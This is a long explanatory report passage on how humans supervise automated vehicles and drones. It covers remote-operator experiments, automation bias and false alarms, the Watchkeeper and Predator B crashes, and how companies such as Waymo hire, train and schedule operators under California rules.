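The Tempe crash is strong evidence against relying on a remote operator to brake at the last moment, but much weaker evidence against remote assistance, which leaves braking to the automation.

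### Experiments with remote operators

People with too little work can interfere unnecessarily as well as miss things. *Overloaded underloaded or in control* (2025) reports an experiment in which people monitored up to nine automated vehicles without performing significantly worse. Those with only three tended to micromanage them and often took over unnecessarily. This suggests that giving each operator fewer vehicles will not always improve supervision, although it does not establish that one operator can safely supervise nine vehicles of other kinds.

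Better information can reduce unnecessary interventions by operators. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* tested a display that showed how long a vehicle had been stationary and gave a visual alert after ten seconds. The alert reduced these interventions, perhaps because operators no longer had to guess whether a stop had lasted too long.

Another possible remedy is to keep operators involved. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people video simulations of a ground vehicle carrying supplies while a drone scouted the route ahead. People felt more responsible when the vehicle sent them takeover requests than when it made every decision itself, and their mental workload did not rise correspondingly. When the drone's pictures conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, people were more likely to take control but did not take significantly longer to decide. The drone's pictures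 could be out of date by the time the vehicle reached each place, so Andersson and Othman recommend showing operators the age of each picture.

#### A vest that signals hazards

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether vibrations could help people monitor cars and drones. The 18 participants, postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University in England, sat in front of three large monitors showing four camera views from a simulated vehicle. After about ten seconds of normal travel, an alert sounded and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second. Hazards could come from eight positions on the ground around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

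Participants wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors, which could indicate the direction of each hazard and, for drones, its height. They used the screens alone, the vest with the screens switched off, or both together, with three trials of each setup for the car and the drone. They did not control anything. After each trial, they reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, then filled in questionnaires about their awareness and workload.

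The awareness score adds ratings of how well people understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was.

| | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

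Across the two vehicles, awareness was significantly higher with the vest, either alone or combined with the screens, than with the screens alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, though an experiment with 18 people could easily miss a small increase. Participants had lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car. The drone trials also had more possible hazards and a more complicated vibration code, so flight itself may not explain the difference.

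In the drone trials, awareness rose by 5.5 points when the vest replaced the screens. Based on the published averages, about 3.3 of those points came from people rating the situation as less demanding, and only about 2 from better understanding. With the screens off, people saw none of the scene, so they may have found it simpler without knowing more about it. Wang and colleagues found a significant improvement in understanding only when people had both the vest and the screens, and a control room would be more likely to use the vest that way.

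Self-ratings have a more basic weakness. People cannot report a hazard they do not know they missed, so someone who overlooks the third drone may feel fully aware. *Buzz Buzz* used a more objective method, pausing a simulated drive and asking people about the situation. Wang and colleagues considered their trials too short to interrupt. They asked participants to describe the hazards, but their paper analyses the ratings rather than the accuracy of those descriptions.

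The simulation also left out the hardest part of monitoring, which is staying vigilant through hours when nothing happens, because an alert announced the danger in every trial. The experiment tested how well people take in a hazard once they know it has begun, and no one's safety was at stake.

The vest's signals were also always correct, because the simulator had the location of every hazard. A real vest could signal only what the vehicle's software had recognised. Uber's software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the collision in Tempe. A vest that vibrated for every detected object would have vibrated more than four seconds earlier, when the software first detected the woman, but it would also have vibrated for every parked car.

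## Over-reliance, false alarms and control station design

An operator whose warning vest vibrated for every parked car would soon start ignoring it. If the vest were almost always right, the operator might stop checking the screens and miss the one hazard it failed to signal. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the first failure disuse, which means neglecting or rejecting automation that would help, and the second misuse, which means relying on automation too much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without adequately checking it, is a form of misuse.

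Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes how to judge whether reliance is appropriate by comparing the automation's accuracy with the operator's. If a car's software interprets lane closures correctly 95% of the time and an operator watching the video does so 90% of the time, the operator will make the results worse by overruling the software whenever they disagree. The same operator may read a police officer's gestures far better than the software does, so no single level of trust suits both tasks.

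Operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves. *Understanding Is Key* describes research with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand. Similarly, a remote operator with a long queue of requests is most inclined to accept the software's suggestion when there is least time to check it.

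### How reliable an aid must be

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 experiments on diagnostic aids, which interpret information and report a condition such as a failing engine. According to Schuler, they found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time.

An aid can be worse than none, even though people could ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* notes that people may go on depending on an aid with a reliability below about 75%, even when they would do better without it. Considering the advice also takes time. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes into two categories. The students answered more slowly with an aid that was right half the time, which is no better than chance, than with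 no aid. An aid that was right 82% of the time did not make them significantly faster either.

The 70% figure is imprecise. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Using 12 studies, they estimated 65%, though the data were consistent with values from 39% to 72%. The original analysis also included only experiments in which people could see the raw information and knew that the aid made mistakes. Operators who see only the software's conclusion are less likely to catch an error, so 70% is useful as a rough warning but is a poor design target.

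The effect of an automated aid also depends on the kind of error it makes. In a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens, people flew a simulated drone while watching gauges for system failures. An aid's false alarms made them worse at watching the gauges, while its misses made them worse at their other tasks, presumably because they had to keep looking at the gauges themselves. A year later, Dixon and colleagues found that people with a 60% reliable aid whose errors were all false alarms did worse at a separate tracking task than people with no aid. But when student pilots watched for nearby aircraft in another experiment, they performed better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. False alarms may do less harm when a person can dismiss them at a glance.

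### Why most alarms can be false

When hazards are rare, even a sensitive and fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet's software assesses 100,000 traffic situations, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. It detects 99% of the dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 5% of the harmless ones. The 100 dangerous situations then produce 99 alarms, and the 99,900 harmless ones produce 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

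99 ÷ (99 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. Yet the software is right in 95% of all situations, far above Wickens and Dixon's 70%. A broken alarm that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. Overall reliability is therefore a bad measure for rare hazards. Rein and colleagues met this problem with Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. It scored well above the cutoff if they counted all the pairs of aircraft that it correctly ignored, and below it if they counted none.

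People find this calculation hard. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians how likely a patient who tested positive was to have a disease. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of patients. Training material for operators could similarly state that about two in every 100 alarms are real.

An operator who has just checked 50 false alarms has good reason to expect the next to be false. The operator may reasonably finish the current task first or look for confirmation before acting, but either choice delays the response to a real hazard. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues studied it in a simulated chemical plant where between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. When few alarms were real and participants could not check them, they ignored many. They ignored far fewer when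 they could check, even if checking took more effort, but they started ignoring alarms again when their workload increased. Live video should therefore help remote operators take alarms seriously, though less so during a surge of requests. The share of real alarms in these experiments was always higher than the 2% in the example.

Raising the threshold means the software needs stronger evidence before it sounds an alarm. This reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more hazards. The stricter setting below is invented, and the last row assumes that an operator spends 20 seconds on each alarm.

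| Per 100,000 situations | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Hazards missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 15% |
| Operator time | 28 hours | 3 hours |

Which setting is better depends on how operators respond to alarms. If they respond in time to every alarm, the sensitive setting catches nine more hazards than the stricter one. If false alarms lead them to ignore a fifth of all alarms or respond too late, the sensitive setting catches only 79. The stricter setting then does better as long as operators respond in time to more than 88% of its alarms.

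Getting better evidence is preferable to raising the alarm threshold. Suppose the software raised an alarm only when a second sensor with the same error rates agreed with the first. If the two sensors made their mistakes independently, the software would miss two hazards and raise about 250 false alarms, so 28% of alarms would be real. But sensors often fail together, for instance in heavy rain.

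### How the control station influences decisions

In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles and found that existing displays did not meet the needs of people who monitor vehicles and step in when something goes wrong. They criticised a tendency to keep old displays after the operator's job had changed. Even small details of a display can affect an operator's decisions.

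The wording of a question limits the answers an operator can give. The Waymo car in Austin sent its operator a question about whether the school bus had active signals, and drove past the bus after the operator answered "No". If the question had been whether the stop arm was extended, folded or not clearly visible, the operator could have expressed doubt more easily.

A vehicle that consults its operator needs a default for when the operator does not respond. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, describe a level of control at which a crewless ship announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time. An operator who is looking elsewhere in effect approves the action. If the ship needed approval instead, it would wait. Waiting is usually the safer default for a taxi parked at the kerb, but not for a ship about to collide.

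Earlier alerts give operators more time but are less certain. Air traffic controllers have one alert that looks two or three minutes ahead, while Conflict Probe looks up to 20 minutes ahead. Rein and colleagues report that controllers generally thought Conflict Probe gave too many false or unnecessary warnings. The same trade-off applies when a driverless car requests help with a distant obstruction, because the obstruction may clear before the car arrives.

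Showing how confident the software is can help operators decide when to trust it, although the results are mixed. Lu Wang and colleagues found in 2009 that people relied more appropriately on an aid for identifying enemy targets when they knew how often its warnings were correct. In an older experiment with only six students, alarms that showed four levels of likelihood worked better than simple on-off alarms only when people had a difficult second task. Another team told people that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, though its actual accuracy was always 75%. Zhang and colleagues report that people who were told the true figure underestimated the aid, while those who were told 90% judged it more accurately. Schuler adds that the stated figure made no difference to how often people followed the aid's advice.

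Explaining the advice may work better than giving a single number. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with a moderately transparent display accepted correct advice less often when the automation was less reliable, but the automation's reliability made no significant difference when the display was more transparent. The extra transparency did not significantly help people reject wrong advice, so it reduced disuse more clearly than misuse.

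#### A camera facing backwards

A misleading camera view contributed to the loss of a British military Watchkeeper drone at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018. As Lynch and colleagues recount, the drone touched down during an automatic landing, but its software did not detect the contact and the drone began to climb for another attempt. It had also drifted off the runway. The crew had turned its camera backwards, a standard step to protect the lens. The video showed grass that seemed to be standing still, so the crew concluded that the drone had landed on the grass.

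The drone's software aborted the landing, and an alert on another screen showed the automatic climb, but it was inconspicuous and made no sound. Four seconds after the software aborted, the pilot ordered the drone to do the same. When nothing seemed to happen, the pilot cut the engine two seconds later. The drone fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

This was disuse because the crew stopped the software during a reasonable second attempt, although they did not know they were overruling it. Lynch and colleagues suggest switching off the video during landing or training pilots in when to use it. Displaying the drone's height and flight mode over the video might be better, because the crew would still have the video and would see at once that the drone was climbing.

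Camera faults can mislead crews in a similar way. In November 2006, a malfunction changed the camera view of a US border-patrol drone during a landing, and the pilot steered it off the side of the runway (NTSB, *Safety Recommendation*, 2007).

### An alert that discouraged intervention

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University found that people intervened more without an alert about stationary cars. They had expected the alert to help people notice when a car needed help. The 24 participants watched videos from three, five, seven or nine simulated cars for 15 minutes at a time and decided which cars to refer to another operator. Each video had a timer for stops, a short message explaining each stop, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after ten seconds.

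In each session, the border did not change at one car's last stop. Without this alert, people intervened significantly more often, whether or not the car needed help. The alert therefore reduced necessary interventions as well as unnecessary ones. Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel uneasy about an unexplained stop and want to act, and that the alert reassured them that the car was aware of its situation.

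The instructions probably contributed to this. They defined amber as meaning that the car had stopped but was expected to move again, so the "alert" was closer to a message that all was well. Participants had also learned to expect it and may have taken its absence to mean that the software had failed. The experiment therefore tested the effect of removing a familiar signal, which may differ from the effect of never having one. Each participant also saw only two stops of each kind without the alert, all at the end of a session.

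The messages had a stronger influence. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. They were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and gave participants no sign of progress. A message such as "passenger fastening seat belt" might prevent many of them. But operators who follow a car's messages this closely may also leave it alone when it is stuck and has not detected the problem.

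### A miniature city for supervising drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows a whole fleet in three dimensions to try to make it easier to follow. The operator wears a headset that adds computer graphics to the real room. It displays a miniature city with small drones flying around the buildings they are inspecting, along with their routes, the points still to inspect and the boundaries that keep the drones away from walls. A flat map and a board listing each drone's status and alerts float beside the city. The operator can turn or enlarge the city, draw a new route in it, or fly one drone by hand while the others continue by themselves.

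An early version automatically rotated the view of the city and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. Pilots could take control faster but lost track of the wider mission, so the designers replaced the automatic movement with a gentler zoom.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used the display to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute sessions. Some drones lost satellite positioning, and others flew home when their batteries ran low. Xu and colleagues paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

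| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The fleet's output was highest with 15 drones, but pilots already knew much less about the drones' safety with 10 than with fewer. One pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". With more drones, pilots stopped improving routes and mostly reacted to alerts. Output per drone was lower with 15, but this does not prove that the pilots were overloaded, because the fleet was running out of its 532 inspection points.

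The calculated fan-out was 10.6 drones. Xu and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because the simulation left out communication delays and other problems of real flights, and they consider 5 to 10 more realistic. Even that range is tentative, because the experiment had only six pilots. Pilots liked the miniature city, but the experiment did not compare it with an ordinary screen, so whether it improves their awareness remains unknown.

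### The Predator crash near Nogales

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The aircraft, which had a 66-foot wingspan, came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot.

The pilot was flying from one of two almost identical consoles, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Either console could fly the aircraft. The NTSB explains that each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was controlling.

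| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle, so before transferring control, the pilot had to move it forward to match the lever on the first console. The checklist for a frozen console included this step.

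Shortly after the pilot began a shift at 3 a.m., the first console froze. The pilot told the agent that they needed to switch consoles, and the agent left the room. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces part of the factual report, records that the pilot was in a "hurry" and did not use the checklist. The lever on the second console was still in the middle position, so the transfer cut off the engine's fuel.

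The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the second console was not showing engine data because the camera operator did not need them. Another screen showed the engine fault among several other highlighted warnings, in no order of importance. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant a lost satellite connection.

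The pilot then deliberately shut down the ground station's data link. The aircraft was programmed to respond by climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set route until the link returned. It turned onto the route, but without engine power it kept descending until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal. To save its battery, it had already switched off its satellite link and the transponder that reported its position to air traffic control. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if the cause had been clear in time.

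#### Why the mistake was possible

NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause of the accident as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which had no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. CBP had approved the pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control room. The instructor was in another building, and the pilot called by mobile phone during the emergency.

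The checklist was the main protection against a dangerous and easily made mistake, and it depended on a person following it under pressure. After the crash, designers proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers were in different positions, which is a much stronger safeguard because it works even when the pilot forgets the checklist. The system would also need to show which lever was in the wrong position, or a pilot with one frozen console might think the other had failed too.

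The emergency was also foreseeable. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice that day before take-off. CBP and General Atomics treated this as routine and restarted the equipment without finding the cause. Before the flight, technicians had swapped the main circuit boards between the two consoles, which could have moved the fault to the backup. Nobody overseeing maintenance for CBP had the engineering expertise to challenge these decisions, and CBP had not systematically studied the drone's hazards.

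Such a study could have drawn on an earlier incident in July 2004, when a US Coast Guard crew changed control positions on a very similar General Atomics drone and accidentally cut off its fuel. The crew restarted the engine. Almost two years later, the Predator B's lever still had both functions.

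## Selecting, training and scheduling operators

The pilot who crashed the Predator B near Nogales had mostly flown an older model of the drone. Experience with one vehicle or task may not carry over to another. Someone who responds well to help requests from a driverless taxi may be a poor remote driver, so an operating organisation has to decide what each operator will do before choosing and training them.

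### What each task requires

| Task | Knowledge and skill | Where a licence or certificate helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a scene | Local traffic rules, hand signals, the limits of cameras | A driving licence covers signs, signals and rights of way | Driving tests do not involve joining a scene partway through on video |
| Giving advice | What the software will do with an answer, and when to admit doubt | Hardly at all | Each company's software is different |
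| Remote driving | Steering with delay and without feeling the vehicle move | A driving licence covers steering and judgement in traffic | Drivers learn with no delay and with the car's movement to guide them |
| Handling a crash | Emergency calls, injured people, whether to move the vehicle | Pilots and ship's officers rehearse emergencies | A driving test barely covers them |
| Managing several vehicles | Ranking problems and switching between vehicles without confusing them | Ship's officers learn to keep a watch and hand it over | Most certificates assume one vehicle at a time |

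Of an operator's tasks, advising the vehicle is the least like anything existing licences test. In Austin, an operator wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The operator needed to know Texas law, but also that the car might drive on after the answer "No", which even a driver with a spotless record has never had to consider.

Experience at sea has similar limits. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, explains that operators of crewless ships lose the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on the technology. An officer on the bridge might notice engine trouble from a change in vibration, but on shore has to find it on a screen. Lynch interviewed operators and derived principles for design and training, which mostly concern understanding software rather than handling a ship. They cover what to expect of the automation,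 how to supervise it, how to process digital information, and how to deal with faults and recover the ship.

### Whom the companies hire

Driverless-vehicle companies look for different backgrounds in their operators. According to their letters to Markey, Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing or other driving jobs, and Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed truck drivers. May Mobility requires experience of remote operations and prefers a degree in a related field. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition.

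A former truck driver may recognise an unusual road closure sooner, while an engineer may better predict how the software will misinterpret it. Which skill matters more depends on the questions the vehicles send, and Motional's figures showed that these can change almost completely within a few years. None of the companies told Markey whether the operators it selects make fewer mistakes than other people would.

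They also check for alcohol and drugs in different ways. Waymo tests a random 45% of its operators every three months. If each draw is independent, the chance that an operator goes a whole year without a test is

0.55⁴ ≈ 0.09

or about one in eleven. Aurora tests applicants, and afterwards tests operators when a manager suspects a problem. At May Mobility, operators fill in a questionnaire before every shift that asks whether they are rested and sober, and a manager then assesses them. The manager's check is the more useful part, because an impaired person is a poor judge of their own fitness.

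### From the classroom to live requests

Motional's training takes about 60 days. The other companies do not say how long theirs takes, but most describe a similar progression from lessons to supervised work. A course based on their methods might teach the school-bus question as follows.

In the classroom, the trainee learns the law on school buses in each state where the cars operate, and what the car does after each answer the operator can give. The trainee then sits beside an experienced operator who is taking live requests. Aurora and Waymo use this kind of shadowing.

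Trainees next work through recordings of real events, seeing what the original operator saw and answering before they learn the outcome. Replays are realistic, but the recorded car cannot react to a different answer. In a simulator, a trainee who wrongly answers "No" can watch the car drive past the children. The instructor can also hide the stop arm behind a tree or delay the video.

After that, the trainee answers real requests under supervision. May Mobility starts this stage with vehicles on private roads before moving to public ones. Finally, the trainee takes a test for each type of request, so an operator might qualify to check whether a car is clean long before qualifying to suggest a path. Zoox gives further training when its tools change or its taxi service expands into a new area.

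Tesla's operators take classes and driving lessons in a car, which makes sense because Tesla allows remote driving. A team leader assesses them, they practise on simulated cases, and the team leader assesses them again before they join the live service. In the driving lessons they learn how the vehicle handles, but they get no practice at steering with delayed video.

### Catching mistakes

Waymo retrains and recertifies every operator every six months. In between, team leaders review samples of each operator's work and hold monthly coaching sessions. An operator who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and cannot return to live work without remedial training. Tesla takes operators off duty for coaching if its audits find a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility turns a badly handled session into a simulation so that other operators can learn from it.

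Sampling works poorly for rare errors. Suppose an operator gives a wrong answer once in 200 requests and a reviewer checks 50 answers a month. The chance that the sample contains no errors is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%. An operator who makes twice as many mistakes would still have an error-free sample in 61% of months, so the reviewer could not reliably tell the two apart. A company can learn more by giving every operator the same difficult replays, because it already knows the right answers and can choose cases that rarely occur.

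Waymo measures both operators' speed and their accuracy. Slow answers hold up traffic, but an operator who spends ten more seconds looking for a school bus's stop arm will appear less efficient, and will appear more accurate only if the sample includes a case where the extra look prevented a mistake.

Removing an operator after an error prevents that person from repeating it but may not fix the cause. If the question on the screen was ambiguous, the replacement may misread it too. Interiano wrote that Aurora may change its tools or procedures after investigating how an error happened. Immediate decertification could also discourage operators from admitting mistakes that no audit has found. Aurora promises not to retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. Waymo did not tell Markey whether operators who report their own mistakes also lose their certification.

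### Experiments on training

Training can help people find rare targets, though not necessarily by sharpening their perception. In 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets. People missed a far larger share of them when 1–2% of the images contained a target than when half did. Several remedies failed, but short bursts of retraining with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. People continued to find more targets after the targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

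People had mainly become more willing to report a target, which would also mean more false alarms. This change is worthwhile for school buses, because a wrong "Yes" only keeps a car waiting for a while. Showing operators a daily set of replays in which signalling buses are common might therefore reduce dangerous errors.

People seem to check an automated aid's advice more carefully after seeing the aid fail. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its advice, although this did not eliminate insufficient checking. The equivalent for remote operators would be training with replays of scenes that the software interpreted incorrectly.

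Practice also affects takeovers. In a 2018 study by Daniele Sportillo and colleagues, 60 people learned to use an automated car from a manual, in a virtual-reality headset or in a simulator. The training method affected how well they took over during a test drive. However, the participants sat in the driver's seat and took the test soon after training.

In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies that they were required to practise regularly. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came up as they usually do in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. They had learned the procedure but had little practice at recognising when they needed it. Operators who know in advance that a training session will cover school buses may have the same weakness.

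None of these experiments involved remote operators or followed people through months of ordinary work. They give good reasons to use unannounced and varied exercises, but they do not show how many errors a given company's course prevents. A company with several centres could find out by introducing a new course at one centre first and comparing error rates on the same types of request.

### Rehearsing what rarely happens

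A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and that they lose more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Casner and colleagues saw a similar difference in a 2014 study of 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly survived years of using autopilots, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A remote operator may likewise remember how to draw a path on the screen but be slower to recognise when drawing one would be a mistake.

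Daily work keeps operators in practice only for everyday problems. Staffing 70 desks around the clock takes about 300 people. If a type of emergency happens once a month across the fleet and one operator handles it each time, each operator will face it about once every 25 years. With a specialised team of 30 handling every case, each member will face it about once every two and a half years. This is a strong argument for a dedicated team such as Waymo's Event Response Team, but even its members would need rehearsals.

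By February 2026, Waymo's operators had used the tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder only in training. Six months between tests may be fine for a task that operators do every day but too long for one they have never done outside training. Companies could set the interval according to how recently each operator has used the skill.

The whole shift also needs to practise together for some emergencies. During the San Francisco blackout, operators fell behind on requests while city dispatchers waited on hold and cars tried to return to depots. Individual lessons in reading dark traffic lights would not have prepared managers to deal with all of this at once. An exercise could send operators a simulated surge of requests while other staff play dispatchers ringing the emergency line.

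### Shifts and fatigue

The companies' working hours differ more than their training does. The averages in the last column assume that operators space their breaks evenly.

| Company | Typical shift | Breaks | Average work between breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and others, number not given | Unknown |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours, daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | 59 minutes |
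| Tesla | 7½ hours of work plus breaks | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | 113 minutes |
| Waymo | 9 hours, day, evening or night | Operators can log out when they need to | Varies |

May Mobility's schedule fits the research on attention best, but even its operators work for longer than the half-hour that Bainbridge thought a person could effectively watch a quiet display. In 2003, Philip Tucker, Simon Folkard and Ian Macdonald studied injuries at a factory where people had a break after every two hours of work. The risk of injury was about twice as high in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one. Tesla's operators work for nearly two hours between breaks. Answering requests is more varied than watching a display and less physical than factory work, so neither finding gives an exact limit for remote assistance.

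Long shifts and night work add to the risk. Folkard and colleagues estimated from industrial accident data that the risk was over a quarter higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour shifts, and about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Aurora's 12-hour night shifts combine the two. However, its operators work only three or four days a week, averaging 42 hours, and leave their desks completely during breaks. They can also take time off for fatigue, and Aurora says it will not penalise them for reporting it.

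Waymo's system depends more on operators noticing that they are tired. Logging out is easy, since the software immediately sends the work to someone else. But tired people often misjudge how tired they are, and an operator may be reluctant to leave when the queue is long. Fixed breaks with the option of extra ones, as at Tesla, do not rely entirely on the operator's judgement.

Overseas centres could reduce night work. In winter, a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in California runs from 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. in the Philippines. But a centre there that also covered the American day would need staff at night, because 11 a.m. in California is 3 a.m. in the Philippines. Waymo did not tell Markey which hours each centre covers.

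### Waymo's operators in the Philippines

In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's operators worked in the Philippines. Daily Dot's *"Fully autonomous" until it isn't* quotes Senator Markey's response: "We don't know if these people have U.S. driver's licenses." Waymo later confirmed that the operators there need only a Philippine licence.

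The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that traffic rules differ between countries and that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test. It also argues that distance increases the risk of delays and lost connections, and that foreign laws may protect data less well.

Waymo replies that it trains these operators for a limited job. The car always controls its own driving, and staff in the United States handle crashes and other complex emergencies. Outside contractors oversee the operators under Waymo's direct supervision. The operators need clean driving records and upper-intermediate English, and they learn American road rules.

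The objection about licences has some merit because a government test is independent of the company, while Waymo designs and marks its own. But American states have their own licences and traffic laws, so the Michigan licence test does not cover Texas law. The operator who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Michigan. We cannot tell from one mistake which centre is more accurate, but it shows that working in the United States is not enough to prevent such errors.

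Markey's office also accepts an exception for a few of Motional's operators, who have no American licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. The office calls this "markedly different" from Waymo's policy. The distinction is reasonable if operators need to know the rules but don't need to be able to handle a car. In that case, an independent written test on the traffic laws of every state an operator serves would address the concern more directly than a licence. Operators in Michigan and Arizona should take it too.

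The Autopian defends Waymo by arguing that the car stays in control and that operators often just answer multiple-choice questions. This argument addresses the fear that someone abroad could drive a taxi into a crowd, but it is weaker against the fear of wrong answers, since the question in Austin needed only a "Yes" or "No".

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the taxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. By that standard, an operator's location matters only if it affects errors, delays or security. The extra communication delay to the Philippines matters little when the operator is giving the taxi advice. For security, Waymo requires company devices with hardware-based login and bans personal electronics from the operations floor, but these measures do not limit what a foreign government could demand.

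That leaves errors, which Waymo already measures. It could publish error rates for each centre, comparing only requests of the same type because the American team handles the hardest ones. Without those figures, neither Markey nor Waymo can show whether the overseas operators are as safe as the American ones.

### What the law requires

California's April 2026 rules do not prevent Waymo's arrangement. They require a valid driving licence, and the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

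California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets stricter rules for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs an individual permit from the department, a licence held for at least three years, and no conviction for drink or drug driving in the past ten years. Companies must also describe how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers. Assistants need only the licence and the company's certification for each type of request they answer. An earlier version of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also required a permit for every assistant, but the department dropped that requirement.

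Certification by request type is more relevant to an assistant's work than a driving licence, but California lets each company design its own tests and sets no pass mark. It also sets no minimum experience for assistants and does not require companies to explain how they manage assistants' fatigue, even though a tired assistant can send a car past a school bus without touching the controls. The rules require assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle and follow instructions from the emergency services, so companies need to train them to talk with those services.

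Drone pilots and ship's officers face different requirements. The drone row below describes ordinary US commercial flights with small drones under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules. The ship row describes STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training.

| Role | Qualification | Tests and experience | Renewal | Limit on hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driver, California | Driving licence and state permit | Three years with a licence; company certification for each task | No fixed interval for retraining | Heavy vehicles only: 11 hours' driving in a 14-hour period |
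| Remote assistant, California | Driving licence | Company certification for each type of request | No fixed interval for retraining | None |
| Small-drone pilot, US | Remote pilot certificate | Written test but no flight test | Online training every two years | None |
| Officer on a crewed ship | Certificate of competency | Time at sea, training and assessment | Every five years | At least 10 hours' rest in any 24 |

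The Part 107 drone certificate shows that a pilot knows about airspace and weather, but not that the pilot can fly. Part 107 also forbids one person to fly several drones at once without special permission, so the certificate is little evidence that someone can supervise a fleet. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for longer flights that would leave more of the training to the operating organisation.

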